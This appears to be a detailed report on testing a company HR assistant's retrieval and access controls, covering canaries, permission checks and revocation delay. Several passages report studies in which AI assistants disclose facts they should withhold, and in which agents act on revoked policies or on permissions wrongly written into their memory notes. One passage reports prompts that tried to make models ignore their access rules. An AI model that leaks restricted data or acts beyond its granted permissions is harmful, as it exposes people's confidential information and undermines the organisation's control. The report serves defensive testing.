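For the staff assistant, the person who owns a policy probably knows best which questions it answers. Seeing a judge model's grade first may influence that person's label. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* records the conditions under which assessors made each label, including whether they saw a model's grade, and the company could do the same.

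Nuggets also have to be labeled. At TREC 2025, models extracted candidate nuggets from the relevant documents, and assessors corrected them and marked each as vital or merely useful. Scores can depend heavily on whether people or software write the nuggets. Zendel and colleagues report that on 25 topics in 2026, the median coverage of vital nuggets across all entries was 0.488 with nuggets that people wrote and 0.155 with automatic ones.

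### Results on public and company collections

The 2025 TREC track used 105 questions, each several sentences long, and a collection of web pages. Assessors labelled results for 22 of the questions. The best of 46 retrieval entries had an nDCG@30 of 0.69. The organisers' baselines scored 0.35 with BM25 keyword search, 0.50 with vector search, 0.60 with a merged search and 0.65 after reranking. The merged search combined vector search with a learned form of keyword search, which alone scored almost as well as the combination. Every entry's top 100 passages included less than a quarter of the known relevant ones.

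The 2026 track had 119 questions and used ClimbMix. Teams chose how many documents to submit for each question, so knowing when to stop was part of the test. Irankhah and colleagues submitted 57.5 on average. According to a judge model's labels, 45.5% of these were relevant, but those relevant documents made up only 11.8% of all the relevant ones in the collection. Yet on the 25 questions with nuggets from human assessors, the submitted documents contained about 91% of the required information, with vital facts counting double. The relevant documents evidently repeated each other a lot, and an estimated 39.6% of documents in the collection have a duplicate. If each document in the company's index contained a different rule, a recall of 11.8% would mean that the system missed most of the relevant rules.

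Keyword search did better than vector search in a test on simulated company documents, the reverse of the order in the TREC baselines. Sun and colleagues used language models to generate about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other files for a fictional technology company, and wrote 500 questions about them. Keyword search found 68.4% of the right documents in its top ten, and vector search found 46.0%. On questions deliberately written to share few words with the documents, keyword search still led, with 43.2% against 24.8%. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that embedding models are trained on public text, which rarely includes internal codenames and acronyms. But the test used only one embedding model, and the generated text contains recognisable patterns that may help some searches.

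A third system, an agent that explored the files with ordinary command-line tools, found 55.8% of the right documents. It did best on questions that required every document on a subject, where it scored 59.0% against 46.5% for keyword search, but it could take up to ten minutes per question. Sun and colleagues checked their labels by pooling results from all three systems and having three judge models vote, but they still call the labels "revisable hypotheses".

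When the search was repeated on samples ranging from 5,000 documents to the full collection, recall fell for both keyword and vector search as the sample size grew. The company should therefore run its retrieval test on the full index, since a pilot with 2,000 documents would probably give too high a score.

### Swapping in the correct passages

The recorded context shows whether the right passage was missing, but not whether the model would have answered correctly with it. To find out, the tester can run each question twice, once with the passages the search found and once with the correct passages in the context. Suppose the staff assistant's results are these:

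| Answer with retrieved passages | Answer with correct passages | Questions | What to suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 410 | Nothing |
| Wrong | Right | 38 | The search |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 | The model, or an incorrect reference answer |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | An incorrect label, or random variation in the model |

The assistant gets 420 answers right with its own search and 448 with the correct passages, so a perfect search would raise accuracy from 87.5% to about 93.3%. Further gains would have to come from the model or from better reference answers. The 22 questions that fail both times may still include search errors, because the search can miss a passage for a question that the model would have answered incorrectly anyway. The tester should therefore also check the passages the search originally returned for those questions.

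The two runs should have the same number of passages. If the tester replaces five retrieved passages with one correct one, any improvement may come partly from removing distracting text. Replacing only one irrelevant passage with the correct one avoids this.

Zendel and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the evidence and changing the model that wrote the report. A smaller model scored 1.267 out of 3 when given the evidence that their stronger system had collected. Their systems that used the stronger family of models for writing scored between 1.867 and 2.333. This suggests that writing was the main bottleneck, though the test again covered only 15 topics.

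*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which the best systems had more trouble finding the right material than answering from it. The benchmark, from Salesforce, has 39,190 synthetic messages, documents and other items. The best system that had to search for its evidence averaged 32.96 out of 100, while the best model that received everything about the relevant product averaged 76.55. An older model averaged only 18.20 with the same material, so better search alone would not have fixed its results. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of search, because the models given the product material still had to find the evidence among many irrelevant items. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

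Some failures happen after the search and the writing. One of Zendel and colleagues' systems searched 12 times and drafted a 922-word report. A review step then prompted it to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the surrounding software accepted it as the complete report, which scored zero. A swap test would have pointed to the model, and only the record of each step showed what went wrong.

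### Relevant but wrong

Relevance labels usually don't record whether a document is still valid. Suppose the company's 2024 policy allows five days of carer's leave and the 2026 version allows ten. Both are labelled relevant, so returning both raises precision, even though the assistant may then quote the old figure.

To test whether the system retrieves outdated policies, a tester could pick 40 policies that have an old and a current version, label the old ones as superseded, and count how often the context contains only the current version, both versions or only the old one. Deleting old versions would prevent the error, but then the assistant could not say how much leave an employee had in 2024. Keeping the dates with each passage at least lets the model tell the versions apart. To measure how long the index stays out of date, the tester should also change one fact in a document and repeat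 a question about it until the system retrieves the new text and no longer retrieves the old text.

Two current documents can also contradict each other, for example when the staff handbook allows five days and an HR web page allows three. No ranking formula can settle which is right, so the company has to record which document prevails or expect the assistant to report the conflict. Sun and colleagues tested 20 questions about conflicting documents, which they made by changing facts in near-copies. The system answered 90% of them correctly with keyword search and 60% with vector search. With only 20 questions, the Wilson interval around 90% runs from 70% to 97%. They leave questions that ask for the latest version to future work.

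A retrieved document can also concern the wrong person, company or country. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) compared search methods on 145 questions about companies' financial reports. For a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, keyword search gave a page from Nike's report a score of 31.59 and the correct Amazon page 31.58, so the Nike page ranked first. Across all the questions, 16.8% of the passages from one keyword-based method and 20.2% from the other concerned the wrong company.

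Two methods based on a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, returned no passages about the wrong company because a fixed rule blocked such passages. Lunyakin did not test keyword search with the same rule, so the result is better evidence for filtering by company than for using a graph. None of the methods strictly filtered by date, and when a question named a financial year, 20.5% to 28.2% of the passages came from another year.

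The scores for correct answers did not reflect these differences. The four methods answered between 10.3% and 11.7% of questions correctly under strict marking, and the system answered the Amazon question correctly even with Nike's page ranked first. The staff assistant could make the same kind of error by giving an employee in Ireland the British leave policy. For such questions, the tester should record both the right document and the wrong one most easily mistaken for it.

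### Checking that the search cannot see the answer key

A search can pass a test because the index contains clues from the test itself. For example, a tester might save the right document for question 17 as "Q17_answer". Lunyakin checked for such clues with a *leakage audit*. Leakage here means test answers reaching the search, not confidential text reaching a user. The audit removed question identifiers, correct answers, labels for the correct sources and details of where documents came from, or replaced them with misleading values. The search still selected the same passages, so it had not depended on any of these clues.

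Although the test passed the audit, the methods searched only 189 short records, which Lunyakin had built from the correct evidence for the benchmark's questions. They never had to find the right page in a full financial report. Lunyakin calls this a comparatively easy setting that probably favours keyword matching, and warns against applying the results to large or noisy collections. The staff assistant's index, with 20,000 full documents, is much closer to that kind of collection.

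This audit would also miss a search model that had trained on the test questions. Zendel and colleagues trained their vector search on queries their own agents had written for the official 2026 questions. They used no official labels and acknowledge that their retrieval result on held-out questions does not show how well the complete system would perform independently.

### Answers that no document contains

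No policy document can answer the question "How many days of leave do I have left?" The assistant has to query the leave system, and testers can't use a list of relevant passages to check whether it did so correctly. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the errors typical of such queries. The model may refer to a table or column that does not exist, use the wrong kind of identifier, or join two tables incorrectly.

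An incorrect join can be hard to notice because the query runs and returns a plausible number. Suppose an employee has taken eight days of leave and has two contracts on file. A query that joins the leave table to the contract table by staff number may count each day twice and report 16.

Different queries can be equally correct, so testers usually compare the results of queries instead of their text. They run the query on a test database with known contents and check the output, a measure called *execution accuracy*. This catches an error only if the error changes the output on the test data. If every employee in the test database had one contract, the faulty query would return the right number and pass.

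Ahmed also compared two agents on 21 questions about synthetic data. One turned each question directly into a query and ran it. The other first checked permissions, identified the customer, validated the query and declined if it lacked the information it needed. The second agent handled 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the first, and gave no confidently wrong answers, while the first gave eight. On the questions both agents answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the checks stopped bad queries but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. Both agents started from the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so the study did not test whether they understood what the user was asking.

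Ahmed recommends scoring each stage separately with known inputs, which extends the swap test to databases. For the leave question, the tester can give the model the correct query result, such as 12 days, and check whether the answer is 12. If it is, but the normal run gives a different number, the fault is in the query or an earlier step.

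## Whether retrieval respects access rights

Under the company's permission statement, the context must include only text that the asker is allowed to read. To meet this requirement, the company needs correct rules about who can read what, and software that applies those rules before any text reaches the model.

### Lists, roles and attributes

If access-control lists name individual users, somebody has to edit many lists whenever an employee changes jobs. *Role-based* rules attach permissions to a role instead, so the company only has to change that person's role.

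*Attribute-based* rules grant or deny access based on facts about the person, the document and the circumstances. One such rule is "A manager may read an appraisal if its subject reports to that manager." A rule based only on roles would have to either let every manager read every appraisal or let none of them read any.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) invented a clinic with 24 people and 105 documents and worked out the right access decision for all 2,520 combinations of person and document. Their rules require a suitable role and, for sensitive documents, an assignment to the person the document is about. These rules permit 259 combinations. In another 367, the reader has a suitable role but lacks the required assignment, so rules based on roles alone would have permitted 626, more than twice as many.

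Access rules also differ in how finely they divide the material. Thornton and colleagues label whole documents, so a reader gets all or none of a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code. Questions to a database need finer rules. Ahmed separates three checks: whether the user may see the person or customer in question, whether the user's role covers that business area and data source, and which fields to hide. If a manager asks for the team's leave balances and salaries but may see only the balances, the assistant could refuse, give the balances and explain that it left something out, or ask the manager to narrow the question. The company has to choose one of these in advance so that testers know whether a partial answer passes.

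### Where a rule can act

Software can apply the access rule before ranking, by first looking up which documents the user may read and then searching only those. The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, calls this *pre-filtering*. If an employee may read 18,000 of the company's 20,000 documents, every search has to take 18,000 permissions into account. Filters can also make fast vector indexes, which search only approximately, miss relevant passages.

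With *post-filtering*, which OpenFGA describes as the most common approach, the software searches all documents, then passes on only the results the user may read. Its weakness is that forbidden documents take up places in the results. Suppose an employee asks how to raise a grievance, and the search fetches 20 passages, all from HR case files the employee may not read. The filter removes all 20, and the employee gets no answer even though the grievance procedure, which everyone may read, ranked 21st.

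The company could also leave the restricted text in the context and instruct the model not to reveal it. Developers can train the model on examples of permitted and refused requests, or adjust its internal activity while it writes. An output filter can remove restricted content from the finished answer. With all of these methods, the text has already reached the model and any tool or log that receives a copy of the context.

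Two results on post-filtering (retrieving first and filtering afterwards) seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues' survey of 118 papers cites Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), in which post-filtering exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. But in Sibo Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), no forbidden item entered any of the 60,000 contexts tested with a post-filter.

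The figures probably differ because they were measured at different points on the request path. The survey's appendix describes the 86.1% as a rate of unauthorized passages *retrieved*, which a post-filter is meant to remove. Sibo Liu counted what was left after the filter. On that reading, 86.1% measures how much the filter has to remove, not how much it misses. The appendix also lists leaks in answers, at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%, so some forbidden text seems to have reached a model in Namboothiri's tests. A buyer who hears either figure should ask where on the request path it was measured.

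### What filtering costs in recall

Sibo Liu studied a similar rule for a personal assistant's memory instead of company documents. Each remembered item carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant learned it, and the software admits the item to the context only if everyone now present is on the list. The experiment used 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. A search with no access rule put forbidden items into 82% of its 100,000 contexts. Five methods that restricted access produced 380,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. Two of the five were Liu's own designs, which check access before ranking and produced 200,000 of those contexts. The other three, including the post-filter, were comparisons.

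A system that returns nothing leaks nothing, so recall matters as much as the absence of leaks. Liu's designs found 97.2% of the evidence that the people present were entitled to see, while the unrestricted search found 67.4%. Restricting access improved recall because facts about other people no longer filled the top five results. On one type of question, adding eight such facts cut the unrestricted search's recall from 97.4% to 61.6%, while Liu's designs stayed at 97.4%. The post-filter matched the designs' overall recall, but it fetched 20 candidates and never had to discard more than a few. The staff assistant's index could easily contain more than 20 HR case files that resemble one employee's question, and these could crowd out the documents that the employee is allowed to see.

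These methods exclude forbidden items by design, so the zero mainly shows that the code follows the rule on conversations from one generator. Liu therefore also ran *mutation tests*, in which the developer deliberately adds a fault to the access code, producing a "mutant", and reruns the tests to see whether they detect it. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails, and a mutant that survives reveals a gap in the tests. Liu's faults included leaving one of the people present out of the check, skipping the check when the software fetches an item directly, and reversing the comparison between the two lists of people. The tests killed 71 mutants, though on an earlier version of the code than the one in the main experiment.

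The staff assistant's tester can do a simple version of this in an afternoon by switching off the permission check in a copy of the system, running the permission tests, and confirming that they fail.

### Three rates

The *unauthorized-context rate* is the share of queries for which the model's context contains text the user is not allowed to read. The *disclosure rate* is the share of queries for which the answer reveals information the user is not allowed to read. The *wrongful-denial rate* is the share of permitted requests for which an access control withholds information the user is entitled to.

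Suppose the tester sends the 60 forbidden questions, and forbidden text enters the context for six of them but appears in only one answer. The unauthorized-context rate is 10% and the disclosure rate is 1.7%. Somebody who read only the answers would report one leak and miss the other five cases, where the model happened to leave the forbidden text out of its reply but might include it next time. Over all 600 test questions, the same six cases would give an unauthorized-context rate of 1%, so a report should always state which questions each rate covers.

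Sibo Liu's results show how little an answer-based test can detect. Forbidden items appeared in 82% of the contexts from the unrestricted search, but only 7 of 9,984 graded answers gave a fact about the wrong person in place of the right one. A test that looked only for such substitutions would have found almost no fault, though disclosure is a broader category.

An answer can disclose restricted information even when the user is allowed to read everything in the model's context. A memo that everyone may read might quote a restricted one, or developers might have trained the model on restricted files. One system in Liu and colleagues' survey cut unauthorized context from 3.84% to zero, but 0.04% of answers still leaked sensitive information.

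The natural denominator for the wrongful denial rate is the 480 answerable questions. If an access rule blocks the answer to 12 of them, the rate is 2.5%. Without this rate, a system that denied every request would look perfectly secure.

### Accounts, canaries and the same question

The tester needs an account for every role and should create each one through the normal login system. A test script that passes a role such as "manager" directly to the search skips the step that attaches the role to the request, and that step may contain the fault.

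A *canary document* is a planted document with a unique invented fact, so that any leak of it is recognisable. The staff assistant's tester could plant these three and ask about each from all three accounts:

| Planted fact | Who may read it | Employee account | Manager account | HR account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Larkspur locker code is 4417 | Everyone | Gets the fact | Gets the fact | Gets the fact |
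| The Quillon bonus pool is £83,150 | Managers and HR | Gets nothing | Gets the fact | Gets the fact |
| Case TR-904 closed on 3 May | HR | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Gets the fact |

The software can search every context for these exact strings. This is more reliable than reading answers, because the model might write £83,150 as "just over eighty thousand". The planted facts must be impossible to guess, because a model could produce one like "Employees get ten days of carer's leave" without seeing the document.

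The table includes six requests that should succeed and three that should not. The six are needed because an assistant that fails to find a fact can appear to be withholding it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MemArena*, simulated 50 people over 15 days and asked their personal assistants for facts that the person asking was sometimes allowed to know and sometimes not. With ordinary memory systems, the assistants revealed a forbidden fact in at most 19% of cases. When they did not reveal it, they refused on grounds of access in only 0.6% of cases. They said they did not know in 71.9% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 27.5%. Even people who were allowed to know the fact received it in at most 3% of cases with nearly all combinations of model and memory system.

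If the HR account also cannot get the closing date of case TR-904, the employee account's failure is no evidence that the permission check works. The tester should repair the search and ask again.

A refusal can reveal that a file exists, as when an employee asks about a colleague's disciplinary file and the assistant replies, "You don't have access to that file." The tester can check for this by comparing the replies to the 60 forbidden questions with the replies to the 60 that no document answers. If the assistant says "no access" to the forbidden questions and "nothing found" to the others, anyone can find out which files exist. Identical replies would prevent this, but then an employee with a good reason to see a file would not know to request access. The company may want identical replies for HR files and refusals that say access is denied for project documents.

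Clarifying questions can reveal names in the same way. If two people match "Sam's case", an assistant might ask which Sam the user means and list both. Ahmed recommends applying the access rule before the assistant shows the list.

### Checking all 60,000 pairs

The tester can run the permission check on every combination of the company's three roles and 20,000 documents, rather than a sample, because the check is ordinary software that takes a role and a document and returns yes or no. At a hundredth of a second each, all 60,000 pairs take ten minutes. The tester then compares the results with the permissions that the document owners set, taken from the original file store because the assistant's index may have copied them incorrectly. Thornton and colleagues ran this kind of check on all 2,520 combinations in their clinic, and their permission gate made the right decision every time.

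The tester should count the forbidden pairs of user and document that the software allowed separately from the permitted pairs that it denied. Suppose the rules permit 57,000 pairs and forbid 3,000. A broken check that let everyone read everything would still be right 95% of the time. The company wants the first count to be zero, and it also wants to know the second.

If no forbidden pair gets through, that result has no sampling error, because the check covered every pair. The 60 forbidden questions are much weaker evidence on this point, since a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate near 4.9%. But the pair check shows only that the permission software gives the right answer when called, not that every route into the context calls it. The assistant might reuse a stored answer that it wrote for a manager, or fetch a document by its number without a search. Questions and canaries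 go through the whole system, so they can expose these routes.

Attribute-based rules increase the number of pairs, because access depends on the person as well as the role. 500 employees would produce ten million pairs, which would take about 28 hours to test at the same speed. That is still practical before a major release.

The bigger limitation is that the check assumes the labels are correct. Suppose somebody saved a disciplinary letter with the permissions of the staff newsletter. The file store and the assistant would both let everyone read it, and the pair check would find no error. To estimate how common such mistakes are, the company could ask document owners to review a random sample of 300 labels. If they find no mistakes, up to 1% of labels, or 200 documents, could still be wrong. A random sample is also unlikely to include many HR files, where a wrong label would do the most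 harm. The tester can look for mislabelled HR files by searching the documents open to all staff for phrases such as "final written warning".

### How well models follow access rules

A company that relies on instructions or training instead of a filter needs to know how often the model gets access decisions wrong. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) took questions from two public collections of database queries and asked them under four roles. One role could see everything, one only some tables, one every table but only some columns, and one very little. Ordinary software worked out the right decision for each request.

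On the harder collection, GPT-4o-mini with the rules in its instructions granted 24% of the requests it should have refused. When a second step checked each draft query against the rules, this fell to 5%. The share of refusals that were wrong also fell, from 35% to 22.5%. A fine-tuned Mistral model had an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 on new questions from the collection it had trained on, but only 0.66 on the other collection. F1 combines the share of forbidden requests that the model refused with the share of its refusals that were right.

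Real company policies are long and full of interacting rules. Every method had trouble with long policies, and the two-step method's score fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.69 on the longest. Klisura and colleagues also cite OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented organisations with hierarchies of permissions, in which GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules applied at once.

The results in *MemArena* were worse. When Zhang and Ma gave the models the relevant conversations directly, so they didn't have to search for them, the models disclosed 75% to 99% of the facts they should have withheld. Adding an explicit marker to the prompt that access was denied made almost no difference, and they still disclosed 71% to 99%. Better search would therefore have made these assistants less safe, because they would have had more confidential facts to reveal.

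All of these were small or older models, and current ones do much better. *DeputyBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of workplace agents, tested whether agents read restricted material before establishing that they were allowed to. Given a checklist to follow, every model succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of the tasks that involved restricted access. The controlled test had only 12 such tasks, and premature reads were more common without the checklist. Even a 97.2% success rate, which would be excellent for a task such as drafting a summary, is not enough as the only protection for HR files, because it means 28 failures in every 1,000 such requests.

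### Fixed checks and learned controls

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions must be deterministic and made outside the model. A deterministic check always gives the same decision for the same person, document and rule. Thornton and colleagues' gate doesn't read the user's question, so no wording can change its decision. When a decision is wrong, someone can trace the error to one label or rule and correct it. Determinism also makes the gate easy to test, because the test on 60,000 pairs would mean little if decisions could change between runs.

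The argument for learned controls is that a yes-or-no access decision is sometimes too crude. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that one question may need a different answer for each group of users. Suppose a memo about an office move mentions the date, which everyone may know, and two planned redundancies, which only HR may know. A single access label on the whole memo would either hide the date from other staff or reveal the redundancies to them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, add that ordinary access control decides what the model receives but has little influence on how the model uses it.

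Both methods rely on the observation that stating the user's permissions in a prompt changes the model's internal activity in a consistent way that depends on those permissions. PERMIT learns a small adjustment to this activity for each permission level and applies it while the model writes. The method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues needs no training. It averages the activity for each department over some example questions, then pushes the model's activity towards the average for the user's own department and away from the others. If the activity is too far from where it should be, the method stops the answer.

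In tests on medical records, the better version of PERMIT leaked restricted information in none of the cases with one model and in 2.5% with another. With instructions alone, the rates were 9% and 42%. When prompts tried to make the first model ignore its rules, the leak rate was 1% with PERMIT and 14% with instructions alone. Such prompts succeeded more often against the method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 8% to 10% of the time, but this was still below the 28% to 31% for instructions alone.

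These improvements over instructions don't show that a company needs learned controls. The permission levels in the PERMIT test were sets of data fields, such as a patient's name or address. An ordinary filter could enforce the same levels if the clinic stored each field separately. Free text like the office memo is a better argument for learned controls, but even there the memo's author could move the information about redundancies into a separate document. Sun, Zhang and colleagues present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

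Learned filters have also done worse than simple ones when compared directly. In one study in Liu and colleagues' survey, an AI filter that judged access by role had an F1 score of 0.89 on 389 queries, while a fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, meant to stop confidential questions from leaving the company, caught 99% of them, but only 74% when the user did not name the project. A database that enforced the access rule on every row had no leaks in 1,000 queries.

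Mislabelled documents are the hardest case for a fixed check, because it enforces whatever the label says. If the disciplinary letter carries the newsletter's permissions, every employee can retrieve it. The survey also mentions defences for graph-based search that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly wrong. A learned control that reads the disciplinary letter might recognise what it is, but both PERMIT and the method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues learn from examples marked with the right permissions, so they too need correct labels for training.

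Thornton and colleagues tested how well six models, one of them in two configurations, could write the labels. The models judged sensitivity correctly for 78% to 86% of documents, but the worst of them reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. When the same documents were labelled five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes did not solve the problem. On 214 disclosures from court cases about US medical privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

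The gap between the two kinds of label makes sense. A document's text usually shows whether it is sensitive, but it rarely shows which roles the organisation has decided to trust with it, and reading the text more accurately would not fill in that missing information.

A model could still help to find wrong labels if a person makes the final decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* likewise describes a role for AI in writing and reviewing policies while people remain responsible for them. However, people might have many flags to review. Suppose 100 of the company's 20,000 documents have the wrong sensitivity label, and a model judges sensitivity correctly 80% of the time. It would flag at least 80 of the 100, but also about 3,980 correctly labelled documents, so roughly one flag in 50 would be a real error. Reviewing only the documents that the model considers highly sensitive and that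 all staff can read would be much quicker.

For the staff assistant, it makes sense to run a fixed check on every document and add a learned control only if the company has mixed documents it can't split. The tester can try both on a canary that looks like an HR letter but carries the newsletter's permissions. The fixed check will let it through. If the learned control or the label review stops it, the company has some protection against wrong labels. Otherwise, the company depends entirely on the labels being correct.

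### When the labels and the policy are both right

Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails because of a fault that came to light in January 2026. Customers had labelled the emails correctly and configured a policy to keep them away from the assistant.

A different rule failed, one that should have stopped the assistant from processing a confidential email for anybody, including its author. A tester who thinks of permissions only as "who may read what" would not write a test for that rule. Tests therefore have to cover every restriction the company has configured, such as labels, excluded folders and data-loss rules.

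The fault also depended on the folder, so one canary per rule would not have been enough. If the staff assistant could read email, the tester could put one confidential and one ordinary canary in each of the inbox, Sent, Drafts, the archive and a shared mailbox. The assistant should find all five ordinary canaries and none of the confidential ones. With a fault like Copilot's, the confidential canaries in Sent and Drafts would appear in the context.

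## Permissions that change, shared conversations and actions

A permission check can be right when it runs and out of date an hour later. Suppose that on Monday a manager moves to a job with no direct reports, and HR removes their access to the managers' bonus memo. If the assistant quotes the memo to them on Tuesday, every check may have worked as designed but used old permissions.

### Following a withdrawn permission

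A permission change takes effect immediately in the file store, but the assistant works from copies, and each can be out of date for a different length of time.

One copy of a user's permissions is in the login session. When a user signs in, the login system issues an access token, a temporary pass that other software accepts without checking again. Wong (2025) explains that tokens in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft tool for software teams, last up to an hour, so a person may keep access for that long after an administrator disables their account. A newer mechanism lets the login system signal an application to stop accepting someone's tokens. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

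Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project that copied permissions from SharePoint, a document store, into a search index. Users who lost access to a document might still see its content until the next indexing run updated the copied permissions. The customer accepted a limited delay.

The way the company withdraws access also matters. Microsoft says in the documentation for a preview version of its SharePoint indexer that the next successful run picks up permission changes to a file that has its own permissions, but an administrator has to request a refresh for changes the file inherits from its folder or site. A test that withdraws access to a single file would therefore not reveal this problem. If HR instead removes the manager from a group, the document's entry may not need to change, and the delay depends on how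 quickly the search gets the new group membership.

A cache, which stores finished answers to save time, can still hold an old answer after the index has been corrected. Conversation history is harder to clean up. Text that entered the context while the manager had access usually goes back to the model with every new message, without a new search or permission check. Long-term memory, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, may contain the bonus figure with no link to the memo. Sibo Liu's memory design records the sources of each note and stops using the note when any source is revoked.

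The company can't make the manager forget the figure, and it might reasonably let them reread old conversations. But the assistant should not use the memo in new answers.

### A timed test of revocation delay

*Revocation delay* is the time from when the source system records the withdrawal of a user's access to a text until that text can no longer reach the user or the model's context for that user. Indexing and caching delays can add up. Suppose the index updates every four hours, each update takes 30 minutes, and the cache keeps answers for an hour. If HR withdraws access just after an update has read the memo's permissions, the index may be wrong for four and a half hours. An answer cached at the end of that period lasts another hour, making the worst-case delay five and a half hours. A withdrawal at a random time would usually give a shorter delay, so the tester should make some withdrawals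 just after an update has read the permissions.

The tester can use the Quillon canary, the planted memo with a bonus pool of £83,150. The tester first asks about it from two manager accounts, so that the figure enters the cache, the conversation history and the memory. At 9:00 the tester withdraws one account's access and keeps the other's. The tester then repeats the question from both accounts every ten minutes, and software searches each context and answer for the figure. The account that still has access shows whether the search still works. To measure how long a login session outlasts its account, the tester disables a third account and keeps using its open window.

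The results might look like this:

| Route | What the tester does after 9:00 | Last time the figure appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source system | Opens the memo in the file store | Not after 9:00 |
| Login session | Asks from the disabled account's open window | 9:50 |
| Index | Asks a new question in a new conversation | 12:50 |
| Cache | Repeats the exact earlier question | 13:40 |
| Conversation history | Asks the old conversation for the figure again | Still appearing after a week |
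| Long-term memory | Asks a new conversation what it has on Quillon | Still appearing after a week |

This deployment's revocation delay is more than a week, although its index was correct within four hours. The context record has to show where each passage came from, because otherwise a leak from memory could look like a leak from the index. The questions can also disturb the test by refreshing the cache or adding notes to memory, so each route should have its own accounts. The tester should then repeat the test for a folder and for a group.

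Yes-or-no questions need a different check. *GateMem* (2026), which tests assistants whose memory several people share, found that such questions easily led assistants to confirm facts that someone had asked to have deleted. If the tester asks "Was the bonus pool £83,150?", the question itself puts the figure in the context, so finding it there doesn't show that the assistant kept the deleted fact. The tester can ask the same question with a false figure and see whether the replies differ.

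### Revoked policies in an agent's memory

When a policy is revoked, rather than a user's right to read it, the user may still be allowed to read the old policy, but the assistant should not act on it. Many memory systems keep outdated records but mark them as invalid, which preserves the history.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with nine scenarios and nine models. Eight scenarios paired a revoked policy with a stricter replacement. Five of the revoked policies let one reviewer approve a software release, personal data be exported to outside vendors, agents read full card numbers aloud, one operator transfer up to $1,000,000, or people in a hurry skip multi-factor login. The other three called for an immediate rollback after any failure, deleting all backups on suspicion of a break-in, or deleting audit logs older than 24 hours.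 The ninth scenario used a stored instruction to grant access.

The *exposure rate* measures the memory system. It is the share of scenario-and-model pairs in which an ordinary search returned the revoked record. The *unsafe-action rate* is the share of trials in which the agent took the action that the revoked record called for, so it also depends on the model. When the researchers wrote the records directly into memory, two configurations had exposure rates of 100% and unsafe-action rates of 44.2% and 42.1%. One was a product called mem0 with its standard filter switched off. With the filter on, mem0's exposure and unsafe-action rates were both zero.

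Pooled over those two configurations, the defences gave these results:

| Defence | When it acts | Unsafe-action rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | After the model reads the record | 37.2% |
| Filter that blocks actions against current policy | After | 18.1% |
| Search limited to records not marked revoked | Before | 0% |
| Limited search plus the instruction | Before and after | 0% |
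| Guard that withholds records marked revoked or contradicted by newer ones | Before | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the model had two conflicting policies and nothing to show which was current. The action filter's 18.1% is probably optimistic, since the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies.

The zeros depend on someone marking the old record. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in ordinary prose and left the marking to the software, three of the five systems marked nothing in any scenario. A fourth, Zep, marked some records but did not pass the marks to the application. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

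A filter can also fail after an agent saves its own conclusion. In further tests on one system, the researchers stored an agent's unsafe decision as a new record. The next agent then took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, even though the filter had removed the revoked policy. The rate was 7.5% when the decision went through the system's normal process for adding memories, which discarded most such notes. A second agent, asked what the policy required, chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first did. Both agents had searched the same memory, so the second was not an independent check.

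### Permissions stored as notes

Memory can also misstate what somebody is allowed to do. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep notes on changing permissions and another act on the notes without seeing the original messages. Fixed software worked out which actions the messages allowed. In one case, a buyer could order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and a later message narrowed this to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model added refreshments to the permission in its notes, although the purchasing record could not grant permission.

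When the notes wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the notes with correct ones, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

One defence, source filtering, kept a permission only if every message it cited came from somebody entitled to grant it. The notes authorised 642 of 2,772 unauthorised test requests before filtering and 149 (5.4%) afterwards, nearly all in the cybersecurity tasks. Those remaining notes cited the right officer but had the wrong scope, dates or revocation status. In most of the cybersecurity failures the researchers traced, the model had tried to save a new list of permissions, but the software rejected the update as invalid and the old list stayed in force. Filtering also cut the share of permitted actions that the second model carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that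 also cited a colleague. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every third update worked better, with 4.9% of unauthorised requests and 95.2% of permitted ones carried out.

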